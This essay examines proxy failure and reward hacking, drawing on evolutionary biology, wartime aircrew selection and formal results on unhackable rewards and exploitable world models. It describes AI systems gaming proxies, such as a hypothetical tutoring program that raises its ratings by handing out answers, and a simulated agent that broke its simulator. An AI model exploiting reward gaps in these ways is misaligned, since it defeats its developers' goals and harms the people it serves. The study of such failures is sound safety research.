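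The proposal requires that scoring well on the proxy has consequences, because otherwise nothing will change in response to it. It also requires that some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others. John and colleagues expect these less useful ways to be more common in complex systems, because such systems offer more routes to any given score, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

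Their best biological example is pregnancy. In the ancestors of humans and other primates, a mother's body used luteinising hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable, and pregnancies without enough of it ended. Embryos evolved the ability to make a similar hormone, chorionic gonadotropin. Mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and embryos came to produce more, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. Here, selection on the proxy made it deteriorate, as the thesis predicts.

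The beetles are different, because bottles did not evolve in response to the males' preferences. In a reply to 20 commentaries on their article, John and colleagues distinguish closed proxy failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for some other reason. Relying more heavily on a merely crude proxy may still help, but in a closed failure it makes matters worse.

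Pressure towards failure does not have to end in complete failure. John and colleagues give several reasons:

- The proxy may depend so directly on the goal that nothing can raise one without the other, as with an index signal.
- Scores may rise for everyone while their order stays the same, so the proxy remains useful for comparisons.
- The regulator may be able to tolerate some error.
- Something else may select among the regulators. A peahen whose taste produces sons too encumbered to survive has fewer grandchildren, and a company that rewards its staff for useless work may go bankrupt.

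The last of these matters most for the claim about natural selection, because it makes survival the check on every proxy below it. John and colleagues call it a hard constraint, but it is hard only at the extreme. An ornament can persist even if it kills half the males, though not if it kills all of them.

The biologist Peter Nonacs objected in one of the commentaries that runaway selection is not a failure. A peahen's success depends on her grandchildren as well as on her sons' health, and a healthy son whom no female wants will give her no grandchildren. If other females prefer long tails, a long tail is an accurate guide to which mate's sons will give her grandchildren. The example above supports him, because a female who chose a short-tailed mate would have sons who were more likely to survive but mated less on average.

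John and colleagues accept this as a valid view, but ask the reader to imagine a second population on another island where the runaway never began. Those birds would waste less energy on display and so have higher average fitness. John and colleagues think there is no single correct goal, and that one can speak of proxy failure only after saying whose goal is meant.

Nonacs is right about the individual peahen, and his point narrows the thesis. Selection on tails makes them a worse guide to a male's health, but not to how many grandchildren he will give her. As with the t-haplotype, whether the proxy has failed depends on whose success one counts. The pregnancy hormone is a better example for John and colleagues, because the interests of mother and embryo partly differ however one counts success.

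### Contraception

Sweetness evolved as a proxy for energy, but the sweetener aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so it can make a drink sweet with almost no calories. The people who drink it usually want this, so John and colleagues call it proxy appropriation, which means using the failure of a proxy for one's own purpose.

Contraception opens a similar gap between sexual desire and reproduction. Sexual desire used to lead to births often enough that humans could evolve without a separate, equally strong desire for descendants. According to United Nations estimates, women had about five children each on average in the 1950s and about 2.2 in 2024. In South Korea the figure is below one. Contraception cannot fully explain the decline, since French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before modern methods existed.

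Writers on AI risk often cite this as a warning, though Sotala and Cannell dispute the argument. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a LessWrong dialogue, quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares's version. He argues that humans are now clever enough to understand inclusive genetic fitness and pursue it directly, but instead they invent condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

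Limiting births did not maximise fitness in a Swedish population studied by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012). They used records of 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants to test whether small families increase fitness in the long run by letting parents invest more in each child. People with fewer children had descendants who did better at school and earned more, but did not have more descendants in later generations.

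Cannell, who judges success by the species as a whole, gives a different answer. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he argues that many people, such as nobles who cared about bloodlines and heirs, have consciously pursued something close to genetic fitness. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* added that genes can spread even if people don't want what benefits genes. People who had never heard of genes have passed on a great many copies of them.

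Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, claiming that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in a broad sense of the term. A commenter replied that this would only suggest that AI systems will become good at surviving, not that they will do what their developers want.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Contraception shows that selection for fitness can produce animals that do not pursue fitness, even when they understand it and have the means. Similarly, few men compete to donate to sperm banks, although a man could have many more children that way than by raising a family. This does not show that humans have failed as a species, and a birth rate that has been low for two or three generations cannot tell us how many descendants they will have. But the size of the human population should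 not do much to reassure an AI developer who wants a system to pursue a particular goal, because most of the population's growth happened while the drives still led to their usual results.

### How selection corrects a bad proxy

Cane toads, which people introduced to Australia in 1935, look like food to an Australian snake that eats frogs, but their skin contains a strong poison. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine (2006) compared red-bellied black snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from areas with toads were more resistant to the poison and less willing to eat toads. The researchers could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses of the poison did not make snakes more resistant. They concluded that the snakes had evolved both differences in fewer than 23 generations.

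A simple model shows how strong selection might have to be for a refusal to eat toads to spread through a snake population in only 23 generations. Suppose that snakes inherit the refusal from a single parent, and that refusers leave 1 + *s* times as many surviving offspring as eaters. The ratio of refusers to eaters then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. For refusers to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, that ratio has to grow 9,801-fold. To do this in 23 generations, refusers would need an advantage (*s*) of about 49 per cent. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it would take about 924 generations, which for humans is roughly 23,000 years.

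Learning lets animals correct some mistakes much sooner than natural selection could. A rat that feels sick after eating an unfamiliar food will usually avoid it afterwards, if it survives. But nausea is another proxy for harm, so the rat would not learn to avoid a slow poison that didn't make it feel sick.

Some bad proxies may persist indefinitely. Selection does not favour a peahen that ignores long tails while other females still prefer them, because her sons will get fewer matings. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* argues that peacocks would fare much worse than their plainer ancestors if food became scarcer or predators more dangerous. The exaggerated preference might then disappear, but the species might also go extinct.

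When selection does replace a bad proxy, the animals carrying it leave fewer offspring. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the size of this loss in 1957. In the simplest version of his model, if the better variant starts at a share *p* of a population of constant size, the total number of deaths or missing births before it takes over is about ln(1/*p*) times the size of the population. For a variant that starts at 1 per cent, the total is about 4.6 times the population. As long as selection is fairly weak, its exact strength hardly affects this total. Stronger selection concentrates the losses into fewer generations, and a population that cannot replace them quickly enough dies out before the better variant takes over. Among the black snakes, those that ate toads suffered the losses, to the benefit of the descendants of snakes that did not eat them.

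## What it means for an ultimate criterion to be unavailable

Natural selection corrected the black snakes' taste for toads without anyone knowing it was a mistake. To correct a proxy reward, a designer has to compare it with the target, and often cannot, for one of three reasons.

The target may be observable only after a decision has to be made. A doctor prescribing a drug to a 40-year-old may want the patient to be healthy at 70. Whether the patient will be healthy is a definite fact, but the doctor has to choose the drug now. The target may also never have been written down. An experienced teacher can usually recognise a good essay, but no teacher has written a rule that would let a program do the same. Or the target may be unsettled, because people want different things or because one person has never decided how to weigh one thing against another. There is then no fact that waiting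 longer or looking harder could reveal.

### Choosing aircrew

Psychologists faced all three problems when they designed tests to select aircrew for the United States Army Air Forces in the Second World War. In *Problems and Techniques*, Robert Thorndike (1947) used the term "ultimate criterion" for the final goal of selection or training. For a bombardier, this might be to drop every bomb in combat as precisely as possible. Thorndike wrote that the complete ultimate criterion is "never available". In a 1949 book, quoted in Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, he called the ultimate criterion "very complex and never completely accessible".

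Combat took place far away and long after the tests, and the records psychologists obtained were incomplete. Success also had several parts, since a bombardier had to fire a gun as well as drop bombs, and a gunner had to help the crew choose targets. Thorndike thought people could settle on an ultimate criterion only by reasoning about what they wanted, which might take "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching". He considered even a superior officer's rating of a man in combat a substitute for the ultimate criterion, which was how well the man performed.

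The programme therefore judged most of its tests by results in training, which came sooner. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) reports that the Army sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed the training, compared with 23.9 per cent of those in the highest. The Navy then tried to measure success in combat. Its psychologists asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would want flying beside them and two they would not. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations "to any marked degree", and the Army's combat studies led to the same conclusion.

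The tests may still have been useful for choosing combat pilots, despite these findings. Selection and training had already removed many of the men with low scores before the combat studies, and a correlation shrinks when the people left in a sample have similar scores. A colleague's opinion is also only a proxy for skill in combat. But the training results could not have shown whether the tests identified good combat pilots either, however accurately the tests predicted who would complete the course.

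### What a measure leaves out and what it lets in

Personnel psychologists distinguish two ways a measure can differ from the ultimate criterion. Criterion deficiency means that the measure omits part of success, and criterion contamination means that it includes something that is not part of success. In Brown's example, an office's measure of an administrative assistant's performance covers typing, punctuality and dealings with clients. The measure is deficient because it omits filing, written and spoken communication, and creativity. It is also contaminated, because it reflects how attractive the assistant is and how much the supervisor likes them.

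These flaws can become exploitable gaps. Suppose an hour of typing adds 2 points to the assistant's score and is worth 2 to the office. An hour of filing adds nothing to the score but is worth 3 to the office, and an hour of chatting with the supervisor adds 3 points but is worth nothing. An assistant who moves an hour from filing to typing gains 2 points while the office loses 1, because the score omits filing. Moving an hour from typing to chatting gains the assistant 1 point and loses the office 2, because the score includes being liked.

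Contamination does not always have this effect. Assistants can do little about how attractive they are, so a score that favours good looks is unfair but may not change how anyone works. But if the company uses the scores to learn whom to hire, it will start to favour attractive applicants, and the average score can rise while the work gets worse. Whether a flaw is exploitable therefore depends on what can change, which is why the definition of an unhackable proxy refers to a given set of behaviours.

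Brown also counts random error as contamination, but Thorndike considered it less serious than irrelevance because a larger sample can compensate for random error but not for irrelevance. Thorndike pointed out that a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school yet be useless for choosing combat gunners. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) makes a similar criticism of military training grades. They are based largely on written tests, so they may depend too much on verbal ability and leave out how well trainees handle equipment.

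### When a metric replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people replace complex values with simplified metrics, and he objects that the metrics distort the values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks distortion does not fully explain it, because every proxy leaves something out and people may still make better decisions with a proxy than without one. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

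He uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. A state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each of which has a lowest possible level. Resources are scarce, and raising any feature always takes more of them. The proxy counts only some of the features, so it is deficient in the psychologists' sense. Maximising the proxy then provably pushes every uncounted feature down to its lowest level. If an uncounted feature were above its minimum, one could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted feature. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

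In one of Neth's examples, value is happiness plus beauty (*x* + *y*), neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Maximising a proxy that ignores one of the two components of value can thus still improve on a poor starting point.

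Neglecting a feature completely is therefore not always worse than doing nothing. Neth adds a condition, called Actual Balance, under which maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. It requires that some uncounted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The world that starts with 3 of each feature meets this condition, but the one that starts with 2 does not. Neth also gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Slightly less significant papers might be acceptable if there were many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. Neth presents this result as a vindication of Nguyen, because it identifies conditions under which value capture does harm.

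The argument assumes that every uncounted feature uses resources that could have raised the proxy. This is true of an assistant's time, since an hour spent filing cannot be spent typing, but less clearly true of a good explanation, which may both please and teach a pupil. Neth also acknowledges that the theorem concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

### Gaps that exist before anyone finds them

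Suppose a tutoring program is rewarded according to the ratings pupils give it after each session, but its developer wants pupils to be able to solve equations ten years later, which is a late target. When the tutor makes pupils work out each step, they rate it 3.9 out of 5 on average, and 60 per cent of them will still be able to solve an equation in ten years. When it supplies the answers, the average rating is 4.6, but only 35 per cent will still be able to. A tutor that switches to supplying answers is exploiting a gap from the first day, but nobody can demonstrate this for a decade. By then the developer will probably have replaced the program several times. A test at the end of the school year would give an earlier warning, but it would be another proxy.

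Now suppose that the developer wants the tutor to help pupils write good essays. Nobody has written this target down as a rule, but a teacher can check it without waiting, by comparing essays by pupils who used two versions of the tutor. If the version with higher ratings leads to worse essays, the teacher has found a gap between the ratings and the target. But a teacher can read only a small share of the essays, and cannot give the developer a rule for judging the rest. If the developer trains a model to predict the teacher's verdicts, the model's predictions become a new proxy. The verdicts can also be wrong, since a confident style may impress a teacher who finds on a second reading that the essay has no argument.

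For both kinds of target, whether the tutor exploits a gap does not depend on whether anyone checks. The definition of an unhackable proxy and the theorem about such proxies that presupposes a true reward still apply even if the developer cannot compute that reward.

### When nobody has settled what is wanted

Linda Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, observes that workers in the same job find it hard to agree on what good performance is. She concludes that choosing a measure is ultimately a judgement about how highly the organisation values different kinds of performance. Suppose the tutor's ratings and the pupils' exam marks both go up, but the pupils become less curious. A parent who cares about marks and a teacher who cares about curiosity will disagree about whether this is an improvement. If nothing makes one of them right and the other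 wrong, there is no answer to whether the tutor has exploited a gap.

The same can happen with one person if her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pair of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Imagine a mother who cannot choose between a tutor who is better for exam marks and one who is better for curiosity. If she were indifferent, one extra mark would decide it. If one extra mark doesn't decide it, her preferences do not rank the two tutors.

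Suppose she gives marks somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and curiosity the rest, with both on the same scale, and has no more exact view. She considers a change worse only if it is worse at every weight in this range. An update to the tutor raises marks by 6 points and lowers curiosity by 8. Its value to her is −2.4 if marks have 40 per cent of the weight and +0.4 if they have 60 per cent, so she does not rank it as better or worse. A second update lowers marks by 8 and raises curiosity by 6. This is worth +0.4 at 40 per cent and −2.4 at 60 per cent, so she does not rank it either. Together, the two updates lower both marks and curiosity by 2, which is worse at every weight.

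If the ratings rose with each update, the tutor has exploited a gap that no one could have detected from either update alone. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can therefore miss a definite loss, even when every comparison is correct.

Neth's argument does not depend on complete preferences. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, which Neth notes need not be complete. The mother may be unable to rank most tutors but still be sure that the current one is better than any that destroys her child's curiosity.

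Preferences can also change during the process. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) models agents that choose their own goals and prefer those at which they expect to do better than they had predicted. A goal loses its appeal once they master it. A pupil like this would want something different every few lessons, partly because of what the tutor had taught.

When people disagree, or when a person's preferences do not rank the options, we can speak of a gap only if we choose another reference point. One candidate is what people would endorse on reflection. A year after the lessons, the developer could show pupils in which sessions the tutor gave hints and in which it gave answers, and ask which kind they would choose again. If most chose hints although the tutor had raised its ratings by giving answers, the ratings would have diverged from the pupils' considered judgement. But the tutor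 may have influenced that judgement. Pupils who have never solved a hard problem unaided may not know what they missed, and people who have adopted a metric as their own value will endorse the metric. Gershman raises the related worry that agents that choose their own rewards might deceive themselves into finding everything rewarding.

The developer could compare the ratings with exam marks, teachers' reports and how often pupils read ahead, a check that depends less on what the pupils have come to want. Thorndike thought that when two imperfect measures correlate highly, the reasons for accepting one lend some support to the other. A low correlation may count against one or both, unless they measure different parts of success. If the ratings rise while everything else falls, the ratings are the most likely to be at fault. Even if all the measures rise, they may share a fault, such as favouring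 pupils who express themselves fluently. Neth likewise warns that a whole set of proxies can omit the same feature.

Complaints can reveal harm that nobody thought to measure. Parents may find that their child can no longer do homework without the program, or next year's teacher may notice that the class gives up quickly. But people complain only about harm they notice, and pupils who like being given the answers have little reason to object, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that there are no gaps.

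### Finding gaps and ruling them out

One example is enough to show that a proxy has an exploitable gap, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every such example among the behaviours that training can reach. Observation alone cannot do this while some of those behaviours remain unchecked against the target, because even if the proxy and the target have agreed in every case so far, another possible target fits those cases equally well but differs from the proxy in an unchecked case.

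A random sample can put a likely upper limit on how common a problem is. If 0.3 per cent of the tutor's sessions exploited a gap, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about one time in 20. But if only one session in 10,000 did, a sample of that size would miss them about nine times in ten. Training can also raise that share, so a trick that was too rare to appear in the sample may become the tutor's normal behaviour. Gottfredson says an organisation should check a measure for "susceptibility to compromise", meaning a loss of validity or reliability with extensive use, before adopting it.

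Neth considers a more cautious procedure: people optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They find gaps one at a time and need to know only whether the target is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. With a late target, the warning may come years after the damage. Other changes can also mislead them. A new school curriculum could make pupils' results fall while the tutor is helping them, or rise while the tutor is harming them. If the target is unsettled, there may be no fact about whether things have become worse. Other methods use slow real outcomes to correct a fast proxy. They treat the proxy as evidence about the target and revise it as better evidence arrives.

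The ultimate criterion could still be available in some cases. Thorndike described following special groups of trainees all the way to the ultimate criterion to find out which earlier measures predicted it. If a tutor could offer only three fixed courses, researchers could follow pupils from each for ten years and check whether the higher-rated course was better in every pair. This would certify the ratings for those three courses and for similar pupils, but not for a program that can write anything. Access is also not a problem if the developer wants only what the program checks, such as winning a game under its rules.

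The remaining possibility is a reason to believe that the proxy cannot rise while the target falls, as with index signals, which animals cannot fake. Such a reason could make up for the missing observations, but it would have to hold for every behaviour that training could reach, including those nobody has yet seen.

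## When a proxy can be exactly free of gaps

Mathematicians can study whether a proxy is free of gaps if they treat both the proxy and the target as known formulas. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, did this for reinforcement learning and introduced the formal definition of an unhackable proxy. The paper found that a proxy cruder than the target can be free of gaps if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. If the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, a useful proxy is free of gaps only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does.

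### A robot that cleans three rooms

In the paper's main example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, written [1, 1.5, 2], and the value of cleaning several rooms is the sum of their values. The proxy reward is 1 for each clean room, or [1, 1, 1], so it leaves out the differences between them. The robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean, including none.

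This proxy has no exploitable gap. The robot can raise its proxy reward only by cleaning more rooms, and that always benefits the owner. Going from one room to two is an improvement whichever rooms they are, because the most valuable single room is worth 2 and the least valuable pair is worth 2.5. Going from none to one or from two to three is also an improvement.

If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy has a gap. A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its proxy reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. The proxy is safe as long as the kitchen is worth no more than the other two rooms together.

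A proxy can also leave out a room and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that if the owner values all rooms equally, [1, 1, 0] is unhackable but [1, 0, 0] is not, because the second proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. They suggest that omissions are harmless if the omitted details matter less in total than any single included detail. This rule of thumb is unreliable. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [0, 1.5, 2] omits only the attic, which is worth less than either other room. But a robot that switches from cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning only the kitchen raises its proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 while the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2.

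In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues concede that they know of no simple rule for telling whether a proxy is free of gaps, and that one has to check that the proxy and the true reward don't rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders. With three rooms there are only 28 pairs of sets to compare, but with twenty there are about 550 billion.

### Returns and rankings

The general definitions use a few symbols. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each action *a* in each state *s*, where a state is a situation the agent can be in. The expected return *J*(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The visit count *F*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s* on average, with later visits discounted in the same way. The expected return is then a weighted sum of visit counts:

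*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*(*s*, *a*).

Let *R*₁ be the true reward, *R*₂ the proxy and Π the policy set, meaning all the policies under consideration.

- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are hackable on Π if it contains two policies π and π′ such that *J*₂(π′) > *J*₂(π) but *J*₁(π′) < *J*₁(π). Otherwise they are unhackable.
- They are equivalent on Π if they rank its policies identically, so that *J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) exactly when *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).
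- A reward function is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same expected return.

A pair of reward functions is always unhackable if the two are equivalent or if either is trivial. A trivial proxy is useless for training because it gives every policy the same score. Equivalent reward functions can assign different rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as does adding potential-based rewards, which shift every policy's expected return by the same amount.

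The cleaning robot's rewards fall between these extremes. The proxy [1, 1, 1] gives all single rooms the same score, although the owner values them differently, so it is neither trivial nor equivalent to [1, 1.5, 2]. An unhackable proxy can leave out distinctions like these as long as it never reverses one.

### Random choices

Now suppose the robot can also choose at random. Each morning it might clean the whole house with 40 per cent probability and otherwise do nothing. This policy earns an average proxy reward of 1.2 and an average true reward of 1.8, while cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, even though the same two reward functions were unhackable on the original eight policies.

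Averaging can open a gap between a proxy and its target, as an exam shows. An examiner who records only passes and fails never ranks a lower mark above a higher one. But suppose the pass mark is 50, one pupil always scores 49, and another scores 50 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The second pupil has the higher pass rate but an average mark of 5, compared with the first pupil's 49.

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper generalises this. If a policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that policy set are equivalent on it. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within some margin of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a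 given state. Skalse's 2025 forum post about the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the set of policies close to a given starting policy. Keeping an agent near its starting behaviour may limit the damage from a gap without removing it.

The proof is geometric. The robot's probabilities of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen serve as three coordinates, so the eight original policies are the corners of a cube and the random policies fill it. Each expected return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so policies with the same proxy return lie on a plane, as do policies with the same true return. One plane of each kind passes through any point inside the cube. If the two planes cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges, and in one of these the proxy return is higher than at the point and the true return is lower. To avoid this, the planes must coincide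 and both returns must rise on the same side.

The same argument works in algebra. The arrows *u* and *v*, each one unit long, point in the directions in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest, and θ is the angle between them. A small step in the direction *u* − *v* changes the proxy return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the true return in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the proxy return rises and the true return falls.

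The arrows for the rewards [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1.5, 2] are only about 15 degrees apart, but a change in the robot's behaviour can still raise the proxy return and lower the true one. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time, then switches to cleaning the attic 60 per cent of the time, the bedroom 51 per cent and the kitchen 40 per cent. The proxy return rises from 1.5 to 1.51, and the true return falls from 2.25 to 2.165.

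In longer tasks, visit counts replace cleaning probabilities. The return is always a weighted sum of visit counts, but not of action probabilities, because an early action affects which states the agent reaches later. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy gives every action some chance of being taken, small changes to the policy can shift the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. The argument therefore applies in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Because the planes are flat, two reward functions that agree on a small open set of policies agree on all policies.

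The paper's abstract carelessly omits equivalent pairs from its summary of the theorem. It states that two reward functions can be unhackable on all random policies only if one of them is constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the mistake and concludes that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy, but a proxy equal to twice the true reward has none.

### Finite lists of policies

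A finite policy set contains no open set, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Skalse and colleagues claimed that on any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) found that this also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single straight line.

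The original claim fails when there are only two policies. If the true reward ranks A above B, a proxy must rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it trivial. The claim also fails for more than two policies if they differ along a single line, as with a robot that can clean only the attic and does so never, half the time or always. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the correction minor, because such policy sets are unusual and the rest of the proof stands.

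One can find such a proxy by starting with a copy of the true reward and gradually changing it into its opposite. By the end every strict ranking has reversed, so at some point policies that were strictly ranked must tie for the first time. The reward function at that point no longer distinguishes those policies, but it has not reversed any ranking. The extra condition ensures that the change can be made without all policies tying at once. For the robot with true values of [1, 1.5, 2], one can raise the kitchen's reward in the proxy. At 2.5 the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, and the proxy is still unhackable. Any further increase reverses their order and opens a gap.

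This proof gives a designer little practical help because its search starts from the true reward. The search also stops at the first tie, so the resulting proxy may be almost as detailed as the original. Skalse's post makes a similar point and calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The proxy [1, 1, 1] is much simpler than the reward it replaces, but the theorem does not guarantee such a simple proxy in other cases.

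It is also hard to make a reward function ignore one distinction without ignoring others. Suppose the owner does not care whether the robot cleans the attic once the bedroom and kitchen are clean. A proxy that adds up rewards for rooms can express this only by giving no reward for cleaning the attic, so it also ignores the attic when the other rooms are dirty.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so training cannot adjust the probability of every word in every context independently. The policies it can represent therefore don't form an open set, and there are too many of them to form a short list. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets without an open subset allow a cruder unhackable proxy while others do not, and they have no complete account of which do. But the argument about arrows still works with the network's parameters as coordinates.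 Wherever the proxy return and the true return rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For a proxy to be free of gaps, the two directions would have to agree at every setting of the parameters where both returns can rise. This would be very unlikely for a proxy that ranked policies differently from the target.

### Learned models of the environment

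Some agents practise in a world model, a program that has learned to predict what will happen after each action. Errors in the predictions can mislead such an agent even if its reward function is perfect. For example, if the model leaves out the ice on a steep path, a delivery robot may learn to take that path because it is quicker in the model, although the robot would slip on the real path and arrive late.

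Bhamidipaty and colleagues define this failure by analogy with reward hacking. A pair of models of an environment is exploitable if, under the same reward function, one policy has a higher expected return than another in the first model but a lower one in the second. They prove that on any policy set containing an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless both produce the same ranking of policies or every policy has the same return in one of them.

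This result needed a new proof because expected return is not linear in a model's probabilities. The proof shows that expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and an equation between them that holds in a small region holds across the whole space of policies. If the returns under two models rise fastest in different directions at any policy, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the directions always agree, both returns rank policies in the same order. The proof also covers reward functions, so Theorem 1 is a special case.

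The guarantee for finite lists of policies does not carry over. A counterexample from the paper has two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms that each have a left and a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, and the right button gives a reward of 1 in the second. A model predicts which room the agent will be in after pressing a button. One policy always presses the rewarded button and gets 1 at every step, another always presses the other button and gets nothing, and a third always presses left. Because the agent is equally likely to start in either room, the third policy's expected reward is strictly between those of the other two, regardless of which room each button leads to.

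All models therefore rank these three policies in the same order, which makes the models equivalent. The agent is completely safe, since no error in its model could make it misrank the policies. But the guarantee that a non-equivalent, unexploitable pair of models always exists fails here, even though the list of policies is finite and the visit counts do not lie on a line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would restore the guarantee.

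They also prove a positive result for designers who can tolerate small errors. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest amount by which the two models differ on the probability that an action leads to one of any given set of outcomes. Call the models ε-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and the difference in return exceeds ε in both models. This cannot happen if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

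*H* = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the designer tolerates an ε of 1, a model with an error of 1 per cent is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent, extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps. No better general guarantee is possible, but particular models can do better. In one of the paper's examples, with a horizon of 10 steps, the bound allowed a disagreement of up to 8.79, but the largest actual disagreement was 0.66.

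Even an ultimate criterion becomes a proxy if a developer measures success in an imperfect simulation. The developer must then know how accurate the simulation is before relying on the safe horizon.

### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

The theorem establishes only that there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Training may never move from one to the other, so the theorem doesn't show that every imperfect proxy will be hacked, although people often summarise these results that way. The 2022 definition has no degrees, and it applies to a pair of reward functions on a particular policy set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blurs this definition by describing most practical reward functions as hackable "to some degree", which treats hackability as a matter of degree and as a property of a single reward function.

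A gap can matter very little, as in the case of the cleaning robot. When the robot can choose at random, the proxy [1, 1, 1] and the true reward [1, 1.5, 2] are hackable. But the policy with the highest proxy return cleans the whole house, which is also what the owner wants most. If training adjusted the three cleaning probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the true reward would rise at every step. Among small changes in random directions that raise the proxy, only about 8 per cent would lower the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot tell from hackability whether the policy that results from training is good or bad.

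The robot does worse when its resources are scarce. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3, and the battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms. Maximising the proxy makes the robot clean the attic and bedroom, for a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3. With a full battery, maximising the same proxy would make it clean all three rooms, so the gap lowers the true reward only because the battery can't last that long. The theorem does not give the size of such losses, which depends on the rewards, the environment and how far the proxy is optimised.

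Some researchers therefore use a weaker definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one by Laidlaw and colleagues for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. By this definition, the proxy is not hackable for the robot with a full battery, because no reference policy could do better than cleaning the whole house.

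Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so it counts gaps that training would hardly ever reach. An agent rewarded for washing dishes could neglect them and solve climate change instead. Switching from that policy to washing dishes would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. But no dishwashing agent will start from a policy that solves climate change. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

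The strict guarantee is still worth wanting because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will find. An agent can improve suddenly by discovering an unfamiliar kind of behaviour. One simulated running animal, for example, learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. The true reward can also rise along with the proxy for a long time and then collapse. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever path training took, without the further argument about what the optimiser will do that a hackable proxy requires.

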